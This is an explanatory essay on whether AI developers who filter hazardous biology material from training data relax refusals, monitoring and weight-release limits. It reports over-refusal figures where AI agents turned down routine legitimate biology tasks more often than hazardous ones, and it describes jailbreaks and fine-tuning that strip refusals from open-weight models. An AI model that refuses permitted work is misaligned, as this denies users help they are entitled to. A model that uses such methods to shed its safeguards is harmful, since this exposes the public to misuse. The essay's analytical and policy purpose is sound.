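# Risk compensation when developers trust data filtering and relax other AI safeguards

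## Data filtering, the other safeguards and the idea of risk compensation

Data filtering is a safety measure that artificial intelligence (AI) developers take before training a model. They search the training text for material on a hazardous subject, such as making biological weapons, and remove it so that the model does not learn the subject. Other safeguards include training models to decline harmful requests, monitoring how customers use them, and deciding who may have a copy.

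A developer who trusts data filtering might put less effort into the other safeguards. That would offset some of the safety that filtering adds, and in a bad case all of it or more. For decades, researchers in other fields have asked whether safety measures have this effect, which they call risk compensation. For instance, they have asked whether drivers in safer cars drive worse.

### How a model learns a subject, and how a filter prevents it

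A language model is a large network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights (or parameters) that are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. With text, the task is usually to predict the next word. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model trained to predict the next word in a great many virology papers gets better at it by learning virology, including the dangerous parts. Post-training follows, needs less computing, and mostly shapes how the model uses what it has learned. The developer shows the model examples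 of good answers, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. This is an argument for filtering the data before training.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to use a program to select which ones to remove. A keyword filter looks for words that are common in hazardous material and rare elsewhere, which takes little compute but is imprecise. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and discards every document that scores above it.

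*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined a list of terms with a classifier to filter knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. A language model drew up the list of telling terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The list came to about 6,000 terms, according to the accompanying blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 92 per cent of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The rest went to the classifier, which is meant to let harmless documents back in, such as a newspaper story about bird flu that might contain two of the terms.

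For the last phase of pre-training, the team ran the filter with and without the classifier. Using keywords alone removed 9.36 per cent of the documents in that phase, while adding the classifier as a second check reduced the loss to 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

Setting the filter's threshold is a judgement, because strict and loose filters both have drawbacks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the AI company Anthropic. They found that an aggressive filter mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried, the most accurate on their test documents was too expensive to run over all the training data, so they used a smaller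 one. They were surprised that when they added the accurate one as a second check, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly better than a model trained with no filter. They guessed that real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to test the classifiers.

So a developer cannot tell from the filter alone how well it has worked. Both teams trained the same kind of model twice, once on data with the hazardous material removed (the filtered model) and once on data that still contained it (the unfiltered comparison model). They kept everything else as equal as they could, including the amount of training data, so that any difference in what the two models can do comes from the filtering. The filtered model's *residual capability* is the hazardous help it can still give. This includes help it can give after somebody has modified it, or when somebody pastes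 a relevant scientific paper into the request, since filtering removes knowledge of a subject but not the ability to read about it. Measurements of residual capability show that filtering has limits.

### Refusals, monitoring and limits on access

*Refusal training* is a form of post-training in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, including those it could answer. The knowledge stays in the weights. EleutherAI contrasts this with a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb, which would be of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refused a question on the subject. With refusal training, the protection depends entirely on the refusal, and users have found many ways round it, known as jailbreaks, such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that this kind of post-training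 rarely changes what a model can do. It typically adds a thin "wrapper", and a little further training can bring the covered ability back.

*Monitoring* checks the requests sent to a model and the answers it gives, without changing what the model knows or is willing to do. Most people use a leading model through a website or a programming interface, so every request and answer passes through the developer's computers. The developer can screen them with a classifier, block the dangerous ones, keep logs, send unusual cases to a person, and close the account of someone who seems to be planning harm. If the model turns out to be faulty, the developer can also withdraw it. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm.

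The remaining safeguard is to limit who gets the model or its weights, and when. A developer can admit a few vetted testers, then paying customers, and publish the weights only later or never. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners examined it under controlled conditions before wider access began, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

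Refusal training, monitoring and limits on access make up what the rest of the discussion calls the *other safeguards*.

### What changes when the weights are public

In an *open-weight release*, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. This is useful because researchers can examine the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to another company, and people with little money can adapt it to their own language. But it also affects every safeguard described so far.

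A developer loses the ability to monitor use as soon as it publishes a model's weights. Requests no longer pass through its computers, so it cannot see them or close a user's account. It can publish its screening software with the weights, but users who do not want it can leave it switched off.

Refusals are released with the model because they are in the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples have been enough to undo techniques that researchers had designed to make open models resist misuse. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can prompt the model to write the examples. One skilled person can remove the refusals and post the modified model for everyone else to download.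 A hosting site may later delete its copy of a released model, but the copies on other people's disks remain, so a developer who discovers a danger a month after release can do very little about them.

The effect of filtering is also carried in the weights, and it is harder to reverse than refusal training. Fine-tuning that removes a refusal exposes knowledge the model already had. If the filter worked, a filtered model lacks that knowledge, and Tse and colleagues point out that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. An attacker has to teach the model the subject instead, which takes good documents on it and much more training. *Tamper resistance* is the term for how hard it is for someone who holds the weights to undo a safeguard. It is a matter of degree, and nobody claims that filtering is impossible to undo.

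Filtering keeps most of its value after a model's weights are published, when monitoring is gone and refusals are weak. A developer could reasonably see this as a reason to filter the data for a model whose weights it already planned to publish, but could also see it as a reason to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and substitution

*Risk compensation* means behaving less carefully because a protective measure makes the risk seem smaller. For example, a driver who fastens a seat belt might feel safer and go a little faster. He need not be aware of the change, and it need not be foolish, because if he wants to arrive early, he has less reason to drive slowly when speed is less dangerous.

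*Moral hazard* differs from risk compensation, although the two often occur together. It means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. In the standard example, the owner of an insured warehouse may spend less on fire precautions because the insurer would pay for the damage, even if he doesn't think fire has become less likely.

Drivers who speed mostly risk their own lives, though they also endanger pedestrians, whereas a developer that relaxes its safeguards mostly risks other people's lives. If someone uses its model to prepare a biological attack, the victims will be strangers, while the company keeps the time and money it saved on safeguards. The company does bear some of the loss through lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its reputation. But a company has no full counterpart to a driver's fear of being killed, so evidence about drivers needs some adjustment before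 it can be applied to developers.

*Substitution* means relaxing another safeguard because the data has been filtered, whatever the developer's motive. The developer may now think the danger is smaller, which is risk compensation, or it may be using the filter as a respectable excuse when the danger falls on others, which is closer to moral hazard. The term doesn't imply that the decision was wrong, only that filtering led to it. A company that planned to keep its model weights private but publishes them because it trusts its filter has made a substitution, while a company that always published its weights and later starts filtering has not. The two look much the same from outside, since both have a filtered model and public weights, but they differ in what they would have done without the filter.

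A developer that trusts data filtering could relax its other safeguards in three ways. It could train refusals less carefully on the filtered subject, with fewer examples or less testing against jailbreaks. It could loosen monitoring, such as by letting its classifiers pass more doubtful requests or by assigning fewer people to review them. Or it could publish the model's weights earlier, or publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. A developer can quickly tighten refusals and monitoring on its own service, but it cannot take back an open-weight release. Early release also causes much of the same harm as the other two, because it ends the developer's monitoring and lets anyone try to remove the refusal training.

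### Measuring the loss

How much a change in behaviour costs is a separate question from whether it happens. The *offset* is the share of a measure's expected safety gain that people lose by behaving differently. Suppose that a stretch of road sees 100 injuries a year. Engineers install a barrier which, if everyone goes on driving as before, should bring the number down to 60. The next year there are 80, and nothing else has changed. The barrier should have prevented 40 injuries and it prevented 20, so the offset is one half. In general, if *A* is the harm without the measure, *B* the harm with it when behaviour stays the same, and *C* the harm that actually follows, then

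offset = (*C* − *B*) / (*A* − *B*).

An offset of 0 means that the measure delivered its full expected benefit, and an offset of 1 means that changed behaviour cancelled all of it. If there had been 110 injuries, the offset would have been 1.25 and the road would have become more dangerous than before. An offset of 0.5 is large, but the barrier is still worth having because it delivers half the expected benefit. Evidence that drivers respond to a safety measure is therefore not enough to show that the measure fails.

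For a developer, *A* is the risk from the unfiltered model with the safeguards the company would normally use, *B* is the risk from the filtered model with those same safeguards, and *C* is the risk from the filtered model with the safeguards the company actually keeps. The same formula applies. Road injuries are frequent enough to count, but the disasters that filtering is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so *A*, *B* and *C* have to be estimated from tests of what the models can do and from assumptions about who would misuse them.

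The first question is whether filtering causes developers to weaken refusals, loosen monitoring or release weights sooner. If it does, the second is whether these changes reduce safety by more than the filter increased it, which would mean an offset above 1.

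## The case that trust in filtering will weaken other safeguards

Even a careful developer might relax other safeguards because it trusts filtering. Suppose it filters material on biological weapons out of its training data and compares the resulting model with an unfiltered one. The filtered model answers far fewer hazardous questions, so the developer concludes, probably correctly, that the risk has fallen. Because it chose its other safeguards for a more dangerous model, it now has a reason to ask whether it still needs all of them.

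Each of those safeguards has drawbacks that people in the company can see. Refusal training makes a model turn away some legitimate requests, such as a student's question about how viruses spread, and customers complain. Monitoring takes staff and computing power. If a company withholds a model's weights, outside developers may build their products on a competitor's model instead. The benefits are harder to see because they consist of attacks that never happen. The developer has to estimate those benefits, and if it trusts its data filter, it has a reason to lower the estimate.

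A developer that trusts its data filter may lower its estimate of the risk too far. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which looks at what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, warns that an organisation gets a false sense of control when it accepts that a component will rarely fail, especially on the manufacturer's word. A developer that builds its own filter is relying on its own assurance. The paper also describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A developer would make a similar mistake if it tested a filter on one model and relied on the result for a far more capable one, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

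If the developer does get it wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

### Pressure from rivals, and what outsiders can see

Competition makes every safeguard harder to keep. A company that spends three more months testing refusals may lose customers to a rival that didn't. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes Robert Trager and colleagues' mathematical model of this kind of race, in which companies can accept more risk in return for better performance. After a safety breakthrough, they can run the same system more safely or give up some of the added safety to run a more powerful one. Competition pushes them towards more power, which can use up the whole safety gain.

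The safety gain remains if companies are already close to the best performance they can afford, because they have little room to take more risk. So in this model, extra risk-taking is most likely to cancel out a small safety improvement among companies that were fairly careful. For filtering, that would mean a developer who keeps a model's weights private for fear of misuse has much more room to relax safeguards than one who already publishes every model and monitors nothing. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems that could make work on AI alignment backfire, and calls risk compensation "the dangerous valley problem".

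*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on racing too. Participants played a development race in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid better, and they often chose it even in the version with the highest private risk, where the maximum was set at 0.9. Competition can apparently make people less cautious even when they alone bear the loss. But a game is a poor model of a company with lawyers and a reputation, and none of the players had a data filter.

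*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies similar reasoning to two rival states. It models how much their willingness to cut corners depends on their relative technical knowledge, their hostility to each other, and how much performance they must give up for safety. Filtering could change the last factor, since it may reduce danger with little loss of general ability.

Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul, under Cold War pressure to return it to service sooner. They think AI developers are also prone to cutting safety work to save time, because they prize speed and fear losing out to competitors.

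People outside a company would struggle to notice most of these changes, and customers and regulators can hardly punish a company for relaxing a safeguard without knowing about it. A company doesn't have to announce that it has halved the number of refusal examples or set its monitoring classifier to let more doubtful requests through. Everyone can see an open-weight release, but outsiders can't see whether the company would have kept the weights private without the filter. They cannot easily check the filter either. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who reported filtering for safety had disclosed the method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the filtering's effect on the model.

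### Relaxing a safeguard without misjudging the filter

A developer's financial reason to monitor a model depends heavily on how much of the harm from misuse it would pay for. In an invented example, monitoring costs the developer $4 million a year and halves the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. The developer would pay for a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost business, so monitoring saves it $5 million a year, which is more than monitoring costs.

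Now the developer filters the training data, which cuts the expected harm by 40 per cent. That leaves $60 million a year without monitoring and $30 million with it. Monitoring now saves the developer only $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it. The expected harm was $50 million a year before the filter and is $60 million afterwards. In the formula for the offset, *A* is 50, *B* is 30 and *C* is 60, which gives

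offset = (60 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 1.5.

The developer in this example drops monitoring because it pays the full cost and receives only a tenth of the benefit, which is moral hazard. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would keep monitoring, which would still save it $30 million a year. Better tests of the filter would not change its decision to drop monitoring, because it already knows exactly how well the filter works.

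Risk compensation can also lead a developer to drop monitoring. Suppose the developer does pay for all the harm, but believes that the filter removes 95 per cent of it. It then expects monitoring to prevent $2.5 million of harm a year at a cost of $4 million, and drops it. If the belief is right, this is sensible, and the expected harm has fallen from $50 million to $5 million. If the filter really removes only 40 per cent, the developer has made a very expensive mistake that accurate tests could have prevented.

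Secrecy mainly worsens moral hazard, because people cannot claim compensation for a decision they never learn about. Competition between developers worsens both moral hazard and risk compensation, because it makes keeping any safeguard a bigger disadvantage.

The offset of 1.5 comes partly from treating monitoring as all or nothing. A developer that could reduce monitoring gradually might lose much less. A large partial loss is more plausible than a complete reversal. Modeling Cooperation found that a safety improvement could raise total risk in their model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and they thought this highly unlikely in practice.

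### A filtering researcher's second thoughts

If the argument is right, developers will first trust filtering too much and then relax another safeguard. Someone who helped make the case for filtering has given testimony about the first step. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper contributed equally as lead authors on *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons.

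When the results came out in August 2025, Casper said in University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues were more cautious in the paper itself, reporting that filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it and calling for several layers of defence. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien also described filtering as effective but with limits and open questions.

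In the autumn of 2026 he added a far less hopeful post to the same page. He worried that companies were treating filtering as "a robust solution", although attackers can still train an open-weight model on the missing material or include it in a prompt. He thinks a robust solution would prevent the model from learning the subject at all, and from reasoning about it when somebody provides the information. He thinks this needs new science because scaling up known techniques won't be enough. He wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable.

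He was also somewhat worried that his own paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". The paper did discuss limitations, but in hindsight he thought it had focused on showing what filtering could do, when it should have tried to show that filtering is not enough once a model's weights are public.

Part of the reason was a forecast that O'Brien now considers bad. In 2025 he had argued that a model with a search tool would add little danger, since attackers with the same tool could find and read the documents themselves. By the time of the new post, AI agents were running his experiments day and night, and they helped him enormously even though he knows how to write code. By the same reasoning, attackers who already have the right papers could gain a great deal from a model that helps them work through the material.

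The post was written before November 2026. It does not appear in a copy of the page from 4 July, and its text refers to "Fall 2026". A reply says the weights for Moonshot's filtered model Kimi K3.1 Pro would be released "next month", which fits the 4 November deadline given in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

O'Brien's statement is evidence that developers trust filtering too much, but not that they relaxed other safeguards as a result. He names no company that trained refusals less carefully, cut its monitoring or published weights that it would otherwise have kept private. He says that open-weight developers seem to have "dropped the ball" on the science of robust protection, but he doesn't claim that they would have invested more without filtering. The evidence of over-trust is also only one researcher's impression, though a well-informed one. Another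 user, who had seen little about data filtering from open-weight developers, asked which companies he meant.

### The comparison with security through obscurity

Computer security experts have long warned against this kind of trust. *Security through obscurity* means relying on attackers not knowing something, such as how a system works or where its weak point is. This can work for years, but an owner who trusts the secret has less reason to fix the weakness it hides, and when the secret gets out, there may be nothing else to stop an attack. Cryptographers therefore try to design ciphers that stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about them except the key.

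Filtering resembles this because it also protects by withholding information, and its protection weakens when someone supplies that information. A developer who relies on filtering could neglect the defences that work in that situation, including training the model to refuse when a user pastes in a dangerous paper, monitoring to detect the request, and making published weights harder to retrain. Casper and colleagues treat the curation of training data and tamper resistance as separate open problems, so progress on one should not be counted as progress on the other.

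The comparison fails because an obscure system hides information from the attacker, while filtering keeps it out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their filtering method without putting any of the missing knowledge back into their models. An attacker who knows that a model is filtered still has to supply that knowledge. This is more work than entering a leaked password, although one person who succeeds can share the retrained model with others.

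In this respect, refusal training is closer to obscurity than filtering is, because it only hides knowledge that the model still has. The comparison with obscurity therefore gives little reason to think that filtering is weak compared with refusals. It does give a reason to expect developers to neglect other safeguards, because when a defence works well against casual attempts, they may not notice that nothing would stop a determined one.

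### Whether a safety measure can make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument that applies to many AI safety measures, including filtering. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall. If a friend gives her chalk for her hands, she will climb higher before she falls, and will die instead of breaking a few bones. In their view, a safety measure that delays an AI system's failure may likewise make that failure worse, by letting the system grow more powerful first.

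The argument needs four assumptions:

1. A serious failure will come sooner or later. They suggest counting events that kill at least 10,000 people.
2. Failures of stronger systems do more damage on average.
3. The safety measure delays the first failure until the system is stronger.
4. It is wrong to do something that you expect to leave the world worse off.

They accept that many ordinary precautions, such as clean scalpels and locked front doors, are harmless because they don't give the danger room to grow. They doubt that AI safety could simply improve faster than the danger does, because protection has to be precise and depends on fallible people, while destruction needs no precision. A single period in which safety fell behind would be enough for disaster. They also suggest that AI which seems safe could attract more money and so make the disaster happen sooner.

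The assumption that failure is certain does not hold for filtering. Once the weights of a popular filtered model are public, somebody will very probably try to retrain it to restore the missing knowledge. But for a retrained model to lead to 10,000 deaths, somebody would also have to want to kill on that scale, obtain the materials and make the weapon work, which may never happen.

The link between power and damage holds only in part. A more capable model could help an attacker more, particularly if it can carry out long projects by itself. But filtering also makes the model less capable in the dangerous subject, whereas chalk doesn't make a climber's fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this kind of exception. They say grips fixed to the rock might be worth having because the climber could use them on her way down as well as up. A filter that still withholds some help after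 an attack is more like these grips than like chalk.

Filtering could delay failure until models are stronger if a company trusts the filter enough to publish the weights of a powerful model when it had planned to publish only a weaker one. There would be no such delay if the company was going to publish the powerful model anyway. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that developers will relax their safeguards, and is only a reason why the result could be so bad if they do.

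It also gives too much weight to the first catastrophe. A filter might prevent several smaller attacks but make one large attack more likely, so total harm could rise or fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the calculation becomes complicated if a disaster is inevitable. For filtering, it is complicated even without that assumption, because a developer would have to compare the attacks a filter prevents with those made possible by releasing a stronger model.

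## The case that relaxing other safeguards can be justified, or will not happen

A safeguard that no longer protects anyone still has drawbacks, so a developer who drops it after filtering may be making a good decision. There is also some evidence that filtering can make refusals easier to train. One person who argued with O'Brien online doubts that the companies O'Brien has in mind matter at all.

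### When a refusal protects nobody

If a filtered model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, refusing a biologist's question about viruses denies the biologist an answer without protecting anyone. The developer could let the model answer such questions and move the effort spent on refusals to a danger that filtering leaves open, such as users who paste a hazardous paper into their request.

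Strict safeguards considerably hinder biologists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones. One routine task, similar to work on antivenoms, asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein without calling it a toxin, so an agent had to examine the attached file to recognise the danger. Wintermute and colleagues think that most refusals were a reaction to the wording of the request.

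Most of the refusals came from classifiers that the companies run on requests and answers, so monitoring blocked more tasks than refusal training did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the company's classifier blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, and they leave each developer to decide how strict to be.

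According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with strict monitoring that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent, although professional biologists still could not use the model for their research.

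An invented example shows what filtering could change. Suppose that one in a million people who ask a certain kind of biology question wants to make a weapon, and that an unfiltered model's answer would add $50 million of expected harm in that person's hands. Each answer then does $50 of expected harm on average. If turning away a legitimate user costs $5, the developer should refuse. A filter that removes 95 per cent of the dangerous help lowers the expected harm to $2.50 an answer, and now the developer should answer. In general, if the filter removes a fraction *f* of the help, answering is right when

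50 × (1 − *f*) < 5,

which means that *f* has to be above 0.9.

Answering these questions still adds a little risk. The offset would count that as a loss because it measures only safety, not what the scientists gain. So a developer can have a positive offset and still have made the right choice.

When the University of Oxford announced the results of *Deep Ignorance*, Stephen Casper said that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". He did not recommend weaker refusals or less monitoring. But if filtering helps with that balance, it must sometimes make it acceptable to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Filtering would then replace another safeguard, which would be justified if the developer had judged the filter correctly.

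It is hard to judge how well a filter works. If the filter in the example removes only 40 per cent of the help, each answer does $30 of expected harm and the developer should keep refusing. Answering with this weaker filter would lose $25 a question, while refusing with the better one would lose only $2.50. A developer who cannot tell which filter it has would therefore need to be about 91 per cent sure of having the better one before answering.

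The usual tests cannot give a developer that much confidence. O'Brien and colleagues measured biological knowledge with about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on things a person would need to know before working on a weapon. They treat this knowledge as a proxy and don't consider it unsafe in itself. A model that does no better than guessing on such a test has probably not learned the subject, but its score is little evidence of what somebody could still get from it by supplying the right papers or retraining it. To justify relaxing a safeguard, a developer would have to let skilled people try to get dangerous help from the model in those ways too.

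### A general model for most people and another for biologists

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote online that the company had looked into data filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. He said that removing only the most specific material had made little difference, and he thought that removing enough to matter would probably make the models much less useful for science. O'Brien, who is now building a lab called Geodesic Research, replied with a suggestion for how a developer could filter heavily and still serve biologists.

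O'Brien answered that much of this conflict disappears if the knowledge benefits a fairly small number of scientists while the danger comes from the general public. The developer would train one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. The general version would go through the usual post-training and serve more than 99 per cent of users. It might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student, which O'Brien thinks is enough for those users. The developer would train the second version further on the removed material and any other sensitive data, and offer it only to people who register, such as biologists.

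In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide biology itself in a similar way. They work at SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological threats, and wrote 542 test questions to show developers where the boundaries should lie. For the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live samples of a high-risk pathogen, they want developers to remove the material from the training data and also train models to refuse questions about it. They would let verified scientists ask a restricted model about methods with both good and bad uses, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. They want models to always answer questions about the rest of biology.

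Neither plan uses filtering to justify dropping refusals on the most dangerous topics. O'Brien keeps the usual post-training for both versions, and Marshall and colleagues ask for two layers of protection where the danger is greatest. They would instead relax the treatment of ordinary biology, where refusals do the most damage to legitimate work.

Registration creates a different problem because it establishes who someone is but not what they intend. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. A person can also divide a dangerous project into dozens of tasks that each look innocent. The restricted model would therefore need closer monitoring than the general one, and the developer would have to protect its weights from theft, since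 they would contain the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the general model.

The plan also depends on a weakness of filtering. The developer makes the restricted version by retraining a filtered model, and an attacker could do the same if the general version's weights were public. O'Brien accepts this, and wrote in the same comment that reasonable debate about such trade-offs is possible only for models whose weights stay private.

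### Building filters and refusals together

Some researchers treat data filtering and refusal training as parts of the same task. If developers do the same, they have less reason to see filtering as a replacement for refusal training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmful content such as harassment, fraud and instructions for hacking. They had a language model rewrite documents with middling scores to explain the dangers, and turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons. They then used those conversations to produce texts, written like educational web pages, on why such requests are wrong.

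They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this material and gave every model ordinary refusal training. Finally, they trained each model a little more on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety but tend to weaken refusals, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
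| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education texts | 23.0% |

The model trained on only the safest documents did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues think its training data included too little harmful material for it to learn how to respond to such material. The best result, about 8 per cent, came from also marking harmful passages with a warning tag during training and steering the model's answers away from text likely to produce that tag.

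These results suggest that a developer who filters should put more work into refusals. But Maini and colleagues filtered for a harmful tone and purpose as well as for dangerous instructions, and their rewriting deliberately kept the facts, whereas a filter for biological weapons is meant to remove them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested something closer to that. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, filtered it out of the training data, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. When they removed only individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from documents, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered comparison model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. When they removed whole documents, the model refused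 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token filter helped because the model only had to distinguish words it had seen in training from words it hadn't. Recognising abuse is harder, since an abusive message may consist entirely of familiar words. This could explain why earlier studies of toxic text, which they cite, found that removing more of it made correct refusals harder to teach. The token filter's result is promising, but *Deep Ignorance* and the experiment at Anthropic both removed whole documents, a method that did badly in Rathi and Radford's tests. O'Brien and colleagues also had some success adding a second defence to their filtered models.

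The developers of at least one recent model, Beam, both filtered its pre-training data and trained a separate version of the model for safety, whose behaviour they merged into the final one (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). However, they filtered for sexual content and personal data, and deferred more specific filtering for individual harms until future models. They therefore had no filter for a hazardous subject that could have tempted them to do less refusal training.

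This is weak evidence of how a company under pressure would behave. Researchers who combine several defences get a better paper, and they have no customers complaining about refusals and no rival about to launch. A company could even use Rathi and Radford's finding to justify doing less. If filtering makes each refusal example more effective, the company can reach its old refusal rate with fewer examples and not try to exceed it.

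A company might also not notice when it had done too little. Straight after refusal training, the models in *Safety Pretraining* looked almost equally safe: the one trained on unfiltered text complied with 1.6 per cent of harmful requests, and the one trained on the full mixture with 0.7 per cent. A large difference appeared only after training on the mathematics problems, so a company that tested refusals once, just before launch, would have missed it.

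### Doubts about whether the problem exists

A critic of O'Brien's post thought the concern was misplaced. In the critic's view, companies that advertise data filtering mostly want the good reputation of open-source software, and the models they publish are poor ones that share a name with better ones. If so, the published models could not help an attacker much, and it hardly matters how carefully the companies train them to refuse harmful requests.

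O'Brien called this a strong claim and didn't accept it. His example was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose benchmark scores are comparable to those of Claude Fable 5. He granted that one could accuse Moonshot of using filtering to look safer than it is. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safety measures. It also reports that the model still did better than Moonshot's previous one. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. O'Brien considered the reduction weak and complained that the headlines left this out.

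The critic replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro was not really at Fable's level, and expected Moonshot to publish the weights of a less capable model than the one it was demonstrating. People can check this prediction by running the same tests on the published weights and the hosted model. Until somebody does, Moonshot's case is reasonable evidence that a company can get favourable headlines by advertising a modest filter, but not that Moonshot relaxed another safeguard.

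Developers who examine their own filters closely may come to trust them less. According to Wei, his company, Anthropic, tried filtering, found it insufficient against weapons misuse, and preferred to rely on classifiers that monitor requests and answers. But Anthropic could choose monitoring because it keeps its weights private. A company that publishes its weights has few alternatives to filtering, so it has more incentive to believe that filtering works.

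Another objection is that worrying about risk compensation can itself do harm, as it has in public health, where similar fears about some protective measures proved exaggerated. In the earlier example, the developer's model would do $50 million of expected harm a year without a filter and $30 million with one if nothing else changed. If relaxing other safeguards cancels half of that reduction, the expected harm is $40 million, so filtering still prevents $10 million a year. A developer who waits a year for the argument to be settled loses that year's benefit, and the loss is permanent for any model whose weights are released in the meantime.

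This is a good reason not to postpone filtering, and O'Brien would presumably agree, since he complained that open-weight developers had barely begun to invest even in this simple method. But it doesn't justify relaxing other safeguards. A developer can filter now and leave its refusals, monitoring and release plans unchanged, at least until it has properly measured the capability that remains after filtering.

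### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that filtering removes some dangerous knowledge and that people can get round it. They disagree about five other matters:

1. How much of a safety gain people usually lose by behaving less carefully. If the typical offset is small, as the optimists expect, developers can filter without much fear of what follows.
2. Whether AI developers behave like the drivers and patients whom researchers have studied. Companies can plan and keep records in a way that a driver doesn't, but most of the harm from their mistakes falls on strangers.
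3. How strong a filter is. O'Brien and colleagues brought their models' scores close to guessing. In the experiment at Anthropic, filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent, which is only a third of the possible reduction.
4. What developers have actually done after filtering. O'Brien believes that companies trust it too much, but neither he nor his critics identified a safeguard that a company had dropped because of it.
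5. Whether a company would keep a promise to maintain its other safeguards. Such a promise would answer most of the worry if it held when a competitor was about to launch a better model, and would be worth little if the company could quietly withdraw it.

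## What road-safety studies found about risk compensation

Road-safety researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure how much of a safety gain people lose by behaving less carefully. Roads suit this question because governments count deaths, new rules take effect on known dates, and a driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians but does endanger them if it makes the driver reckless.

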